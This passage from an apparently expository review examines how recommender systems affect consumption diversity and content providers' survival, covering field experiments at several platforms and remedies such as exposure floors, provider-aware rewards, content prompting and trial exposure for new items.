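Individual diversity did not clearly change. Shoppers showed signs of exploring more, but they tended to explore the same things. For example, the top subcategory shared buyers with 61 other subcategories instead of 43. The evidence on individuals is weak, though, because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks.

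Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products sold more in absolute terms while losing market share. Their other figures make this doubtful for recommendations based on purchases. The top quarter of subcategories rose from 81.5 to 84.0 per cent of sales, so the share of the other three quarters fell from 18.5 to 16.0 per cent. Purchases per user rose by only about 5 per cent, which implies that those three quarters sold about 9 per cent less.

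The Spotify podcast experiment found the opposite pattern, with lower individual diversity and higher aggregate diversity under personalisation. Part of the drop in individual diversity could have come from new listeners with narrower tastes, so Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with or without personalisation. Among these listeners, individual diversity fell by about 11 per cent, almost the same as without this adjustment.

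The measure of aggregate diversity was how much listeners differed in the podcast categories they chose. This difference can grow even if no additional podcast attracts listeners. The increase came from the app's home screen, where the suggestions appeared, with no clear change in the rest of the app.

In early 2025, Netflix compared newer recommendation algorithms with older ones in a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers. A control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others got each improvement as Netflix introduced it. According to Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, the improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, but had little effect on the least popular titles.

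Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender shows a hit whenever it cannot identify what a user would like best. Suppose 50 per cent of users would like a hit best, 35 per cent a moderately popular film and 15 per cent a niche film. The recommender identifies 60 per cent of the users who prefer the moderately popular film and 10 per cent of those who prefer the niche one, and shows the hit to everyone else. The hit then gets 77.5 per cent of recommendations, the moderately popular film 21 per cent and the niche film 1.5 per cent.

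If better technology raises the two success rates to 80 and 12 per cent, the moderately popular film's share rises to 28 per cent. The niche film's share rises only to 1.8 per cent, and most of its potential audience still gets the hit.

The three experiments differ in what the recommender replaced.

| Experiment | Users compared with | Length | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail | Users with no recommendations | 2 weeks | Fell |
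| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Users shown a list of popular podcasts | 2 weeks | Rose |
| Aridor and colleagues, films and series | Users of an older recommender | 60 days | Rose |

These results are compatible because a recommender can concentrate consumption more than no recommendations would, but less than a bestseller list would. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations produced the same ordering. The studies also differed in their algorithms, products and measures, so the comparison group may not explain all of the difference in results.

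*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses a model of viewers' choices, fitted to two million users, to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Recommending the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12 per cent, and going back to matrix factorisation would reduce it by 4 per cent. Both would make consumption much less diverse. Recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16 per cent and barely increase diversity. Modern personalisation can therefore spread viewing almost as widely as random recommendations, at least within a catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

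People also consumed more with the tested recommender in all three experiments, so there is no sign that the average user was worse off. But higher engagement doesn't always mean higher welfare, and Holtz and colleagues leave the effect on welfare to future research. Niche users could also have been worse off even though average consumption rose.

### Can choice improve while concentration grows?

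The optimistic view of online markets is called the long-tail argument, after a book by Chris Anderson. A physical shop has limited shelf space, so it drops products that sell slowly. An online shop can list far more products, and search tools and recommenders can help the few people who want a rare item find it. Anderson expected this to move demand from hits to niches.

Some evidence suggests that selling online can increase diversity. Lee and Hosanagar cite a 2011 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that compared a clothing retailer's online and catalogue sales of the same products. Online sales were spread more evenly, though the study could not separate the effect of recommendations from that of search. Aridor and colleagues cite research showing that digital technology greatly increased the number of new products and substantially benefited consumers.

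Users with unusual tastes may have more to choose from even if shares become more concentrated. Suppose a platform has 100 songs with ten plays each. It then adds 100 niche songs that get one play each, and one of the original songs becomes a hit with 500 plays. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.59, and the effective number of songs falls from 100 to about 10. But no original song has lost plays, and some listeners are playing songs that were not available before.

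Whether this benefit lasts depends on what providers need. A finished song can stay online at very little cost, but a musician who needs a regular audience may stop making new songs without one. The catalogue can therefore keep growing while the number of active musicians falls.

Online markets may do more for moderately popular work than for the smallest niches. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Benner and Waldfogel that documents the continued production of medium-budget films. They also cite a 2025 study by Lüke, which found that moderately popular books are more strongly represented in online bookshops than in physical ones.

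Figures for individual titles don't show whether attention is spread across providers. If one studio makes 50 moderately popular films, viewing can shift from a few hits to those films while the studio's share grows. The retail, podcast and Netflix results above cover products, categories and titles, so they are only indirect evidence about concentration among providers.

### What can trends and listening habits tell us?

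Popularity became more concentrated on some early platforms. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, compared data from different periods at Netflix, Amazon and the film-rating site MovieLens. On all three, the most popular items gained share and the tail of less popular items became shorter.

The paper links these trends to recommendations, and its simulations show that recommendations could produce them. But researchers can't identify the cause from the trends alone. If a service's first users are film enthusiasts and later ones mostly watch hits, concentration rises even if nobody changes what they watch. Advertising, popularity charts and changes to the catalogue can also favour hits. To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would need to know what similar users would have chosen without it.

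A recommender could be doing harm even if the trend is stable. New creators may be arriving as quickly as established ones leave, which would keep the total number of creators steady even as some niches lose their only good provider.

Comparing different ways of using the same platform has similar problems. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed the listening histories of more than 100 million Spotify users. It represented songs as vectors, with songs that often appear in the same playlists close together, and measured how similar each user's songs were to the average of that user's songs. By this measure, someone who plays two Beatles songs has less diverse tastes than someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

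For the vast majority of users, music from radio stations and from personalised or curated playlists was less diverse than music they chose themselves. People whose listening became more diverse over a year also tended to choose more of their own music. But people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for music when they want something different. The recommended category also included playlists compiled by editors, so the comparison does not isolate the algorithm's effect.

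The Spotify data suggest that users may lose out when their listening narrows. Among highly active subscribers, those with the least diverse listening were 3 percentage points more likely than average to have left a year later, while those with the most diverse listening were 7 points less likely. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the most diverse listening were 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers than those with the least diverse.

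If variety makes people more satisfied, a recommender that narrows their listening could harm them and the platform. But keen music fans may listen more widely and be more willing to pay, whatever the recommender does. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether variety is the cause. Their data also measure the diversity of each user's listening, so they don't show whether listening overall became more concentrated on a few artists.

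### Why short experiments can miss the loss of providers

Platforms usually run an A/B test on a new recommender, giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who keep the old one. This works well for detecting quick changes in user behaviour but is poorly suited to detecting the loss of providers, because both groups usually share the same catalogue.

Suppose a niche provider gets 1,200 views a week and needs 1,000 to continue. A new ranking would halve its views. If the platform tests the ranking on 10 per cent of users, the provider still gets 1,140 views and stays. The platform sees no provider leave and adopts the new ranking for everyone. The provider's views then fall to 600, and it leaves. Any test on less than a third of users would have left it with enough views to continue.

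A larger test can be misleading in a different way. If half of users get the new ranking, the provider gets 900 views and leaves, so both groups lose its content. Users with the old ranking lose more, because they were watching it twice as much as users with the new one. The provider's departure could make the new ranking look better by comparison, even though the new ranking caused that departure.

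Another problem is that a short test can measure how a recommender divides attention among existing titles, but not how that division affects which titles providers make next. A creator may take months to give up, and a television series usually takes longer than 60 days to commission and produce.

Short tests can also make harm look easier to reverse than it is. The effects of the Spotify experiment faded quickly after it ended, and Holtz and colleagues suggest that a platform could change course if recommendations had undesirable effects on consumption. That may be true for listeners, whose habits returned towards normal, but a podcaster who quits because they lost their audience may not come back when the ranking changes.

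Losses in a small niche can also be too small to notice in overall results. If 0.1 per cent of users watch half as much as they otherwise would, average viewing falls by 0.05 per cent. A modest improvement for everyone else would more than offset this. To find the loss, the platform would have to examine those users separately, and so know in advance which niche to check.

Tastes can change slowly too. Samsun Knight, who writes about how people come to enjoy unfamiliar styles, argues that a platform will explore too little if it judges results before tastes have had time to develop. A jazz recommendation that gets few plays this week might be the start of a lasting interest, but it would look like a failure in a test that ends next week.

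Researchers outside the platforms have even less data. Barlacchi and colleagues cite limited access to company data and short observation periods as reasons so much work on feedback loops relies on simulation. The Instagram experiment on reward weights avoided the problem of a shared catalogue by giving each group of users its own creators, but it lasted only three weeks.

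## Which remedies have been tried, and what do they cost users?

Platforms have tried to support smaller providers without knowing how many would otherwise leave. Giving one provider more exposure leaves less for others, so some users see items they like less. The size of that loss depends largely on how much the platform knows. Constrained matching and the look-ahead policy need detailed knowledge of users' tastes and providers' needs, while a simple boost needs much less. The remedies in this table also differ in how much knowledge they need.

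| Remedy | What the platform must know | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum exposure for every provider | How often it shows each provider | Good matches, some of them for content nobody wants |
| Minimum exposure in proportion to demand | How well each provider suits each user | Good matches, mainly among users who partly like the supported content |
| A reward for helping providers | How each provider would respond to being shown | More or fewer good matches, depending on the size of the reward |
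| Advice to providers about unmet demand | Tastes for content that doesn't exist yet, and providers' skills | Little, unless the platform promises an audience |
| Trial exposure for new items | Which items have too little data | Some places in the feed |

### A minimum audience for every creator

An exposure floor guarantees each creator a minimum share of all recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate its effects in an example with three creators and three groups of users, where each user gets one recommendation. The table shows what a recommendation of each creator is worth to each user.

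| User group | Number of users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The myopic policy shows Creator 1 to the first two groups and Creator 2 to the third. Creator 1's exposure is then 200/210, or 95 per cent, Creator 2's is 10/210, or 5 per cent, and Creator 3's is zero. A creator with exposure x stays with probability

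p = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (x − 0.10)))

A creator's probability of staying is 50 per cent at an exposure of 10 per cent and 99 per cent at 15 per cent. Creator 2 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of staying. Once Creator 2 leaves, the best remaining option for group 3 is worth 0.2 instead of 0.9.

With a floor of 15 per cent, each creator gets at least 31.5 recommendations on average. Creator 2 already has 10, and can get the other 21.5 with the least loss to users if the system redirects users from group 2, who lose 0.5 each. Creator 3 needs 31.5 users, who lose 0.9 each. The total value to users falls from 189 to about 150, and nearly three quarters of that loss comes from showing Creator 3, whom nobody prefers.

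De Pasquale and colleagues therefore also consider an opportunity floor, which sets a minimum for each creator's exposure divided by the total value all users would get from that creator. This total is 59 for Creator 2 and only 1 for Creator 3. A floor of 0.53 gives Creator 2 the same 31.5 recommendations but Creator 3 only about half a recommendation.

| Policy | Total value at first | Total value later | Later value to each user in group 3 |
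|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 189 | 182 | 0.2 |
| Exposure floor of 15 per cent | 150 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Opportunity floor of 0.53 | 178 | 178 | 0.9 |

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance over time, but in this example even the opportunity floor leaves the total lower than it would be without Creator 2. The ten users in group 3 gain 7 in total, while group 2 loses about 11. A lower floor reduces the overall loss but makes Creator 2 more likely to leave. If Creator 2 gets 11 per cent of recommendations, the total is about 182, the same as without Creator 2, and the chance of Creator 2 leaving is still 27 per cent. The floor mainly moves value from group 2 to group 3, so the case for it depends on how much weight the platform gives to its worst-served users.

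An opportunity floor also relies on the platform's current estimates, which tend to underrate creators with little data. De Pasquale and colleagues note that a platform might still want to support Creator 3, who might be the only one to represent some political viewpoint or might make better content after a period of support.

### Meeting the target over time

A platform can meet a floor over a week instead of every hour. Suppose a sports channel needs 100 views by the end of the week. Each view lowers users' total match value by 0.3 on Monday, when few sports fans are online, and by 0.05 on Saturday. Giving the channel 50 views on each day lowers the total by 17.5, while giving it all 100 on Saturday lowers it by 5.

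De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple way to spread the exposure over time. The platform ranks each item by

match + b · max(0, exposure due so far − exposure received so far)

where b sets the strength of the boost. If a provider is due 700 views in a week and has received 200 after three days, it is 100 views behind. With b = 0.001, its items get an extra 0.1 until it starts to catch up. The calculation is fast enough for live ranking. It also follows from a standard method for maximising match value subject to a floor, in which the boost acts as the price of falling short.

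Under this rule, exposure should build up at a steady rate, so the platform would start boosting the sports channel before Saturday. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest using demand forecasts instead. The platform also has to choose the targets, which they treat as a separate, slower problem of maximising long-run value. The look-ahead policy is one approximate way to do this.

### Rewarding the benefit to providers

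EcoAgent, the experimental recommender in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, has no floor. It learns by reinforcement learning to choose recommendations that maximise

(1 − λ) · user's utility + λ · (provider's utility if shown − provider's utility if not shown)

Both utilities include discounted future rewards. The difference in brackets is the provider's uplift, and λ is its weight. At λ = 0 only user utility counts, and at λ = 1 only provider uplift does.

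A full calculation would be much harder, because each recommendation also affects all the providers that the platform didn't choose. EcoAgent avoids this by assuming that a provider who isn't shown reacts the same way no matter who is shown instead. The total utility of all providers is then the uplift of the one shown plus a baseline, the total if none of them were shown. The baseline is the same whichever provider the platform picks, so the system can ignore it. The assumption could fail if, for example, losing a place to an imitator discourages a creator more than losing it to someone in a different genre.

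The platform also can't observe what would have happened without a recommendation, so EcoAgent uses a neural network trained on providers' histories to predict each provider's utility with and without one.

The simulation had 50 users and 10 providers, and each provider started with 20 items. The researchers tested each version in 50 runs of 20 steps. Providers could make more items, change topics or leave, but no new providers could join. In the main version, a provider's satisfaction grew with the logarithm of its accumulated exposure and user feedback.

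Raising λ increased providers' rewards and kept more of them on the platform. Up to about λ = 0.6, users lost little, and at some settings they did better than with the version that considered only users. Values near 1 noticeably reduced users' rewards, though users still did better than with random recommendations.

These benefits depend on diminishing returns to attention. Suppose one provider has 10 units of past feedback and another has 1,000. One more unit raises the logarithm of feedback by 0.095 for the first and 0.001 for the second. If a user's match is 0.70 with the smaller provider and 0.74 with the larger, the recommendation is worth 0.3975 for the smaller provider and 0.3705 for the larger at λ = 0.5, so EcoAgent would choose the smaller one. If each unit of feedback raised satisfaction by the same amount, both providers would gain equally and EcoAgent would choose the larger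 one because it matches the user better.

When the researchers made satisfaction linear in the simulation, changing λ made little difference. They then let half the providers gain satisfaction faster than the others. EcoAgent favoured the more responsive half, which raised providers' total reward but left fewer providers on the platform than the version that considered only users. The researchers suggest rewarding the change in a provider's chance of staying instead.

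That change would send exposure to different providers. In the formula from De Pasquale and colleagues, raising a creator's exposure from 10 to 11 per cent increases the creator's chance of staying by 23 percentage points. Raising it from 4 to 5 per cent adds only 0.4 points, and above 20 per cent the gain is close to zero. A little extra exposure is therefore best given to providers near their threshold, whereas a logarithm favours those with the least exposure.

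The field experiments on posting fit diminishing returns, but they don't provide the probabilities of leaving that the revised reward would need.

### Telling providers about unmet demand

A recommender can estimate how much users would like an item that nobody has made yet, because it can calculate their affinity for any point in the space of content. Content providers mostly see how their own audience reacts. *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) proposes that the platform share some of what these estimates show by suggesting a type of content to providers and, if necessary, promising an audience for it.

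In one model, a creator's reward equals their users' utility, which in a simple case is the creator's skill times the audience's affinity. Suppose a creator earns 40 from pop. They estimate their jazz skill at 0.8 and expect an audience of 30, so they expect to earn 24 and never try it. In fact, 80 users want jazz, which would bring in 64. If the platform promises an audience of 51, the creator expects 40.8 and switches. After seeing the real audience, they stay with jazz without any further promise.

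A creator who only half trusts the platform might expect an audience halfway between their own estimate and the promised one. A promise of 51 would then be too low, but a promise of 80 would raise their expectation to 55 and their expected earnings to 44. The platform can first build trust with promises it can easily keep, such as a guarantee of the creator's current audience.

Promises don't work on creators who badly underrate themselves. If the jazz creator believed their skill was 0.3, the platform would have to promise more than 133 listeners, but there are only 80. The platform could instead suggest intermediate steps, as in Prasad and colleagues' example of a creator who succeeds with snorkelling videos and becomes more confident about scuba diving. Finding the shortest series of steps is NP-hard, but Prasad and colleagues describe a fast method that finds a series at most a constant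 factor longer than the shortest.

Coordinating several providers is harder because the platform can't promise the same users to all of them. Suppose two creators would each do better at the other's topic. The platform has to plan both moves together, because if it moves one creator first, both briefly make the same content and users who want the other topic have nothing to watch.

Prasad and colleagues tested joint plans on small problems with 5 or 10 providers and 50 or 100 users. Prompting raised average user utility by 5.8 to 10.7 per cent on artificial data and by about 3.5 per cent on MovieLens data, compared with the best policy that adapted its recommendations without prompting. These gains varied widely between cases. Adapting recommendations to what providers made raised utility more, by 18 to 62 per cent over a fixed matching.

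Users may have to accept some weak recommendations while the platform delivers a promised audience, and providers bear the cost of making something new. The largest obstacle is that the model assumes the platform knows each provider's true skill at content they have never made, as well as what the provider believes about their own skill and audience. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. With 50 types of content, 10 providers, 100 users and 5 periods, commercial software found no workable plan in 12 hours.

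### Giving new items a trial

Exploration means showing users items whose appeal is uncertain. Large platforms have been able to test it on real users because it doesn't require them to know how providers will respond.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports Google's experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. Su and colleagues note that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. To avoid the problem of a shared catalogue, they divided the videos as well as the users. For example, two groups, each containing 5 per cent of users, might each see only their own separate 5 per cent of the videos.

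The control group used the standard recommender. In the other group, the platform reserved some places for videos that were new or had received little positive feedback. A video lost this support once it received a set number of positive interactions, such as likes. The researchers then counted how many videos went on to succeed without that support.

| Positive interactions after support ended | Time allowed | Change in number of videos (per cent) |
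|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4 |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5 |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2 |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0 |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8 |

This is strong evidence that the standard recommender was failing to recommend videos with wide appeal. The evidence about niches is weaker, because the counts don't show which subjects the videos covered or whether users with unusual tastes found better matches.

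The difference between the groups kept growing. Su and colleagues attribute this to providers in the exploration group creating more videos that went on to succeed. This suggests that trial exposure can prompt providers to supply more content, but the researchers leave the size and causes of this effect to future work.

To estimate the effect on users, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment. They removed a different random part of the catalogue for each user in one group. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. It was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that could attract an audience. They infer that exploration, which increases this number, makes users more satisfied in the long term.

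That inference is reasonable but indirect. Removing videos at random takes away established favourites as well as new videos, and adding videos may help less than removing them hurts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could level off once the catalogue is large enough.

Another experiment tested a different exploration method directly on users. The usual method ranks videos by the model's best estimate of each match. The new one ranked them by a random draw from the range of plausible values, so a video with an uncertain score of 0.70 could sometimes rank above one with a more certain score of 0.74. Over six weeks, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. The number of topics that users responded to positively rose by 1.25 per cent, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

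So exploration doesn't always make recommendations worse for users, even in the short term. But each group in this test had only 0.3 per cent of traffic, too little to change the catalogue much. The gains probably came from users discovering things they liked, so these gains don't measure the benefit of keeping more providers on the platform.

### What happens when a test divides the catalogue?

Dividing the videos keeps one group's results from affecting the other's, but leaves each user with less choice. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by giving all groups the same recommender. With 10 per cent of viewers in each group, reducing the share of creators available from 70 to 10 per cent cut the time viewers spent on exploration content by 12.3 per cent. In a smaller group, with 2 per cent of viewers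 and 2 per cent of creators, that time fell by 29.8 per cent. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

Even a small share of a huge catalogue contains a lot of content, so one might expect the loss to disappear on a large platform. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, keeping a share p of n candidates lowers the average best match by about

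ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.58)

Keeping 10 per cent then costs 24 per cent with 10,000 candidates and 16 per cent with a million. If exceptional matches are more common, so that the chance of a match better than x falls as x^(−α), the loss approaches

1 − p^(1/α)

With α = 10 and p = 0.1, this is 21 per cent regardless of the platform's size. The results at Snap were consistent with this second pattern, which would mean that even a very large catalogue can't make up for losing most of its creators.

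The comparison between Google's two groups is still valid, because both had equally small catalogues. But it measures the effect of exploration on a platform with a fraction of the usual content. On the full platform, the recommender could fill the exploration slots with better candidates, so users might lose less. It would also have more established videos to recommend, so new ones might be less likely to keep an audience after their support ended.

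### Trials that waste fewer views

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, describe a later Google system that tries to avoid showing new videos to the wrong people. It estimates each video's average satisfaction rate μ and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. It doesn't show the video to a user whose predicted satisfaction is below

μ − 2σ

Suppose 60 of a video's first 98 viewers were satisfied. With a starting assumption of one satisfied and one dissatisfied viewer, μ is 0.61, σ is about 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.51. The system would not show the video to a user with a predicted satisfaction of 0.45. The rule is less strict when the platform has less data. After only five viewers, three of them satisfied, the cutoff would be 0.22, so the same user could still see the video.

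In a live test, this filter reduced exploration views by 20 per cent and increased the number of videos ready for normal recommendation by 10 per cent. Users were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. The filter improves targeting but doesn't remove poor videos. If almost nobody likes a video, its average is low, so even users who would dislike it can pass the filter.

Pinterest, where people save and search for images, has combined trials with efforts to make its predictions fairer to new content. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, found that its models relied heavily on past engagement, which new items don't have. During training, they randomly hid some of these engagement figures so that the models had to learn more from the content itself. They also gave items a ranking bonus of

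a / √(1 + b · views)

where a and b are settings. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, an item starts with a bonus of 0.1, which falls to 0.05 after 300 views and 0.01 after 9,900.

Better predictions should harm users' recommendations less than a bonus does, because they raise a new item's rank only when it seems a good match. In tests on one part of the site, improving the information used for ranking raised engagement with little-seen items by 18.5 per cent. A separate pool of promising new items raised it by 16.9 per cent, and the basic bonus by 3.1 per cent. These figures come from separate tests with different starting points, so they are only a rough guide to which method works best. Gudmundsson and colleagues set strict limits on how much each change could reduce overall engagement.

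To measure the long-term effects of new content, Pinterest kept one group of users on content created before the experiment began. Another group also got new content, but Pinterest removed an equal amount at random to keep the two catalogues the same size. New content reduced engagement at first, but later gains in retention outweighed the loss. In 2025, new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5 per cent, several times its effect on other sessions.

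This shows that users benefit from new content but doesn't isolate the benefit of exploration, since a greedy recommender would also show some new items. The effect on successful sessions was 24 per cent larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49 per cent larger elsewhere. Gudmundsson and colleagues credit their system for the increase, but new content could also have improved for other reasons.

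The number of successful providers on Pinterest, meaning those with more than a set share of all engagement, rose by 99 per cent in a year. That is the most direct figure on provider diversity from any of these platforms, but there was no control group. It also doesn't show how many providers left, or whether the newly successful ones served niches.

### Finding viewers for each creator

Kwai has a system that takes each new video and looks for the best users to show it to. According to Chen and colleagues, the system gives more weight to predicted likes and comments than an ordinary recommender does, and less to watch time, which creators can't see. A user could therefore get a video they are likely to comment on instead of one they would watch for longer.

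The system also has to find people who will open the app, since only about 30 per cent of Kwai's users do so on a given day. It limits how many of these videos each user can receive, so the burden doesn't fall too heavily on any one user. Chen and colleagues report that the system significantly improved creators' experience, which was its aim. This result doesn't show that more creators stay or that users end up with more varied content.

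### Do viewers lose out when small creators get more exposure?

Hu, Huang and Zhang (2024), in *Traffic Allocation Optimization on Video Sharing Platforms*, measured what small creators contribute to viewing by hiding half of those creators' content from one group of viewers, on the same platform where they tested the boost for small creators. Overall engagement went up, especially among less active viewers.

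The most active viewers responded differently from the average, spending less time on the platform when they saw fewer small creators, according to *Small video content creators may be mightier than they look*, a CUHK Business School article about the research. The researchers think these viewers want more variety, which small creators are more likely to provide.

How much users lose when a platform supports small creators therefore depends on which users see those creators' work. The platform could show more of it to active viewers, who seem to want it, and less to occasional visitors. This would resemble constrained matching, but it would also make small creators depend on a narrower audience.

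The experiment measured just the immediate effect on viewers. Only 4.5 million people saw fewer small creators, while 9.1 million still saw the usual feed, so the test might not show whether creators would later leave and reduce the early gain in engagement.

The boost to small creators was also an inefficient way to get more videos, since their output rose much less than their exposure. Google's results suggest a better reason for trial exposure: finding good videos that already exist. Such a trial can be worthwhile even if creators don't respond to it.

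### Does exploration support poor content?

Some trials will go to content that few people want. Pinterest limits this waste by choosing promising items in advance and ending a trial once even an optimistic estimate of the item's appeal is too low. Google ends support once an item has enough positive interactions to compete without it. Both rules avoid the permanent support that an exposure floor gives Creator 3.

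Suppose each new video gets 500 trial views, and each view lowers a user's match value by 0.2, for a total loss of 100 per video. If a successful video later reaches 100,000 people and gives each of them 0.05 more than they would otherwise have had, it adds 5,000. The gains therefore cover the losses if at least one video in 50 succeeds.

A niche video might reach only 1,000 people but give each of them 0.5 more value. That adds 500 in total, so at least one trial in five would have to succeed to break even. A platform that judges trials by total value will therefore favour videos with a large potential audience. If better targeting lets the platform test the niche video on 50 likely fans instead of 500 people, the trial would reduce total value by only 10, and a success rate of one in 50 would again be enough.

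### Can providers game the system?

De Pasquale and colleagues point out that rewards for early engagement encourage click farms and bots, which imitate real users. Guaranteed trials could reduce the demand for fake engagement, because honest creators would no longer need it to get noticed, but the trials also create new ways to exploit the system.

If every account is guaranteed 100 views, a provider with ten accounts is guaranteed 1,000, so providers could gain by opening more accounts. An opportunity floor has the same weakness, because ten copies of a popular channel would each appear to have high demand. A bonus for items with few views could encourage creators to delete their videos and upload them again. Fake likes could keep a poor item in a trial that would otherwise end.

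A platform can make this harder by setting limits per provider instead of per account, and by recognising repeated uploads. It can also judge each trial only by the reactions of users it selected at random. A click farm could still send thousands of likes, but few would count, because it couldn't choose who took part. However, with random selection, more of the users in each trial would see something that doesn't suit them.
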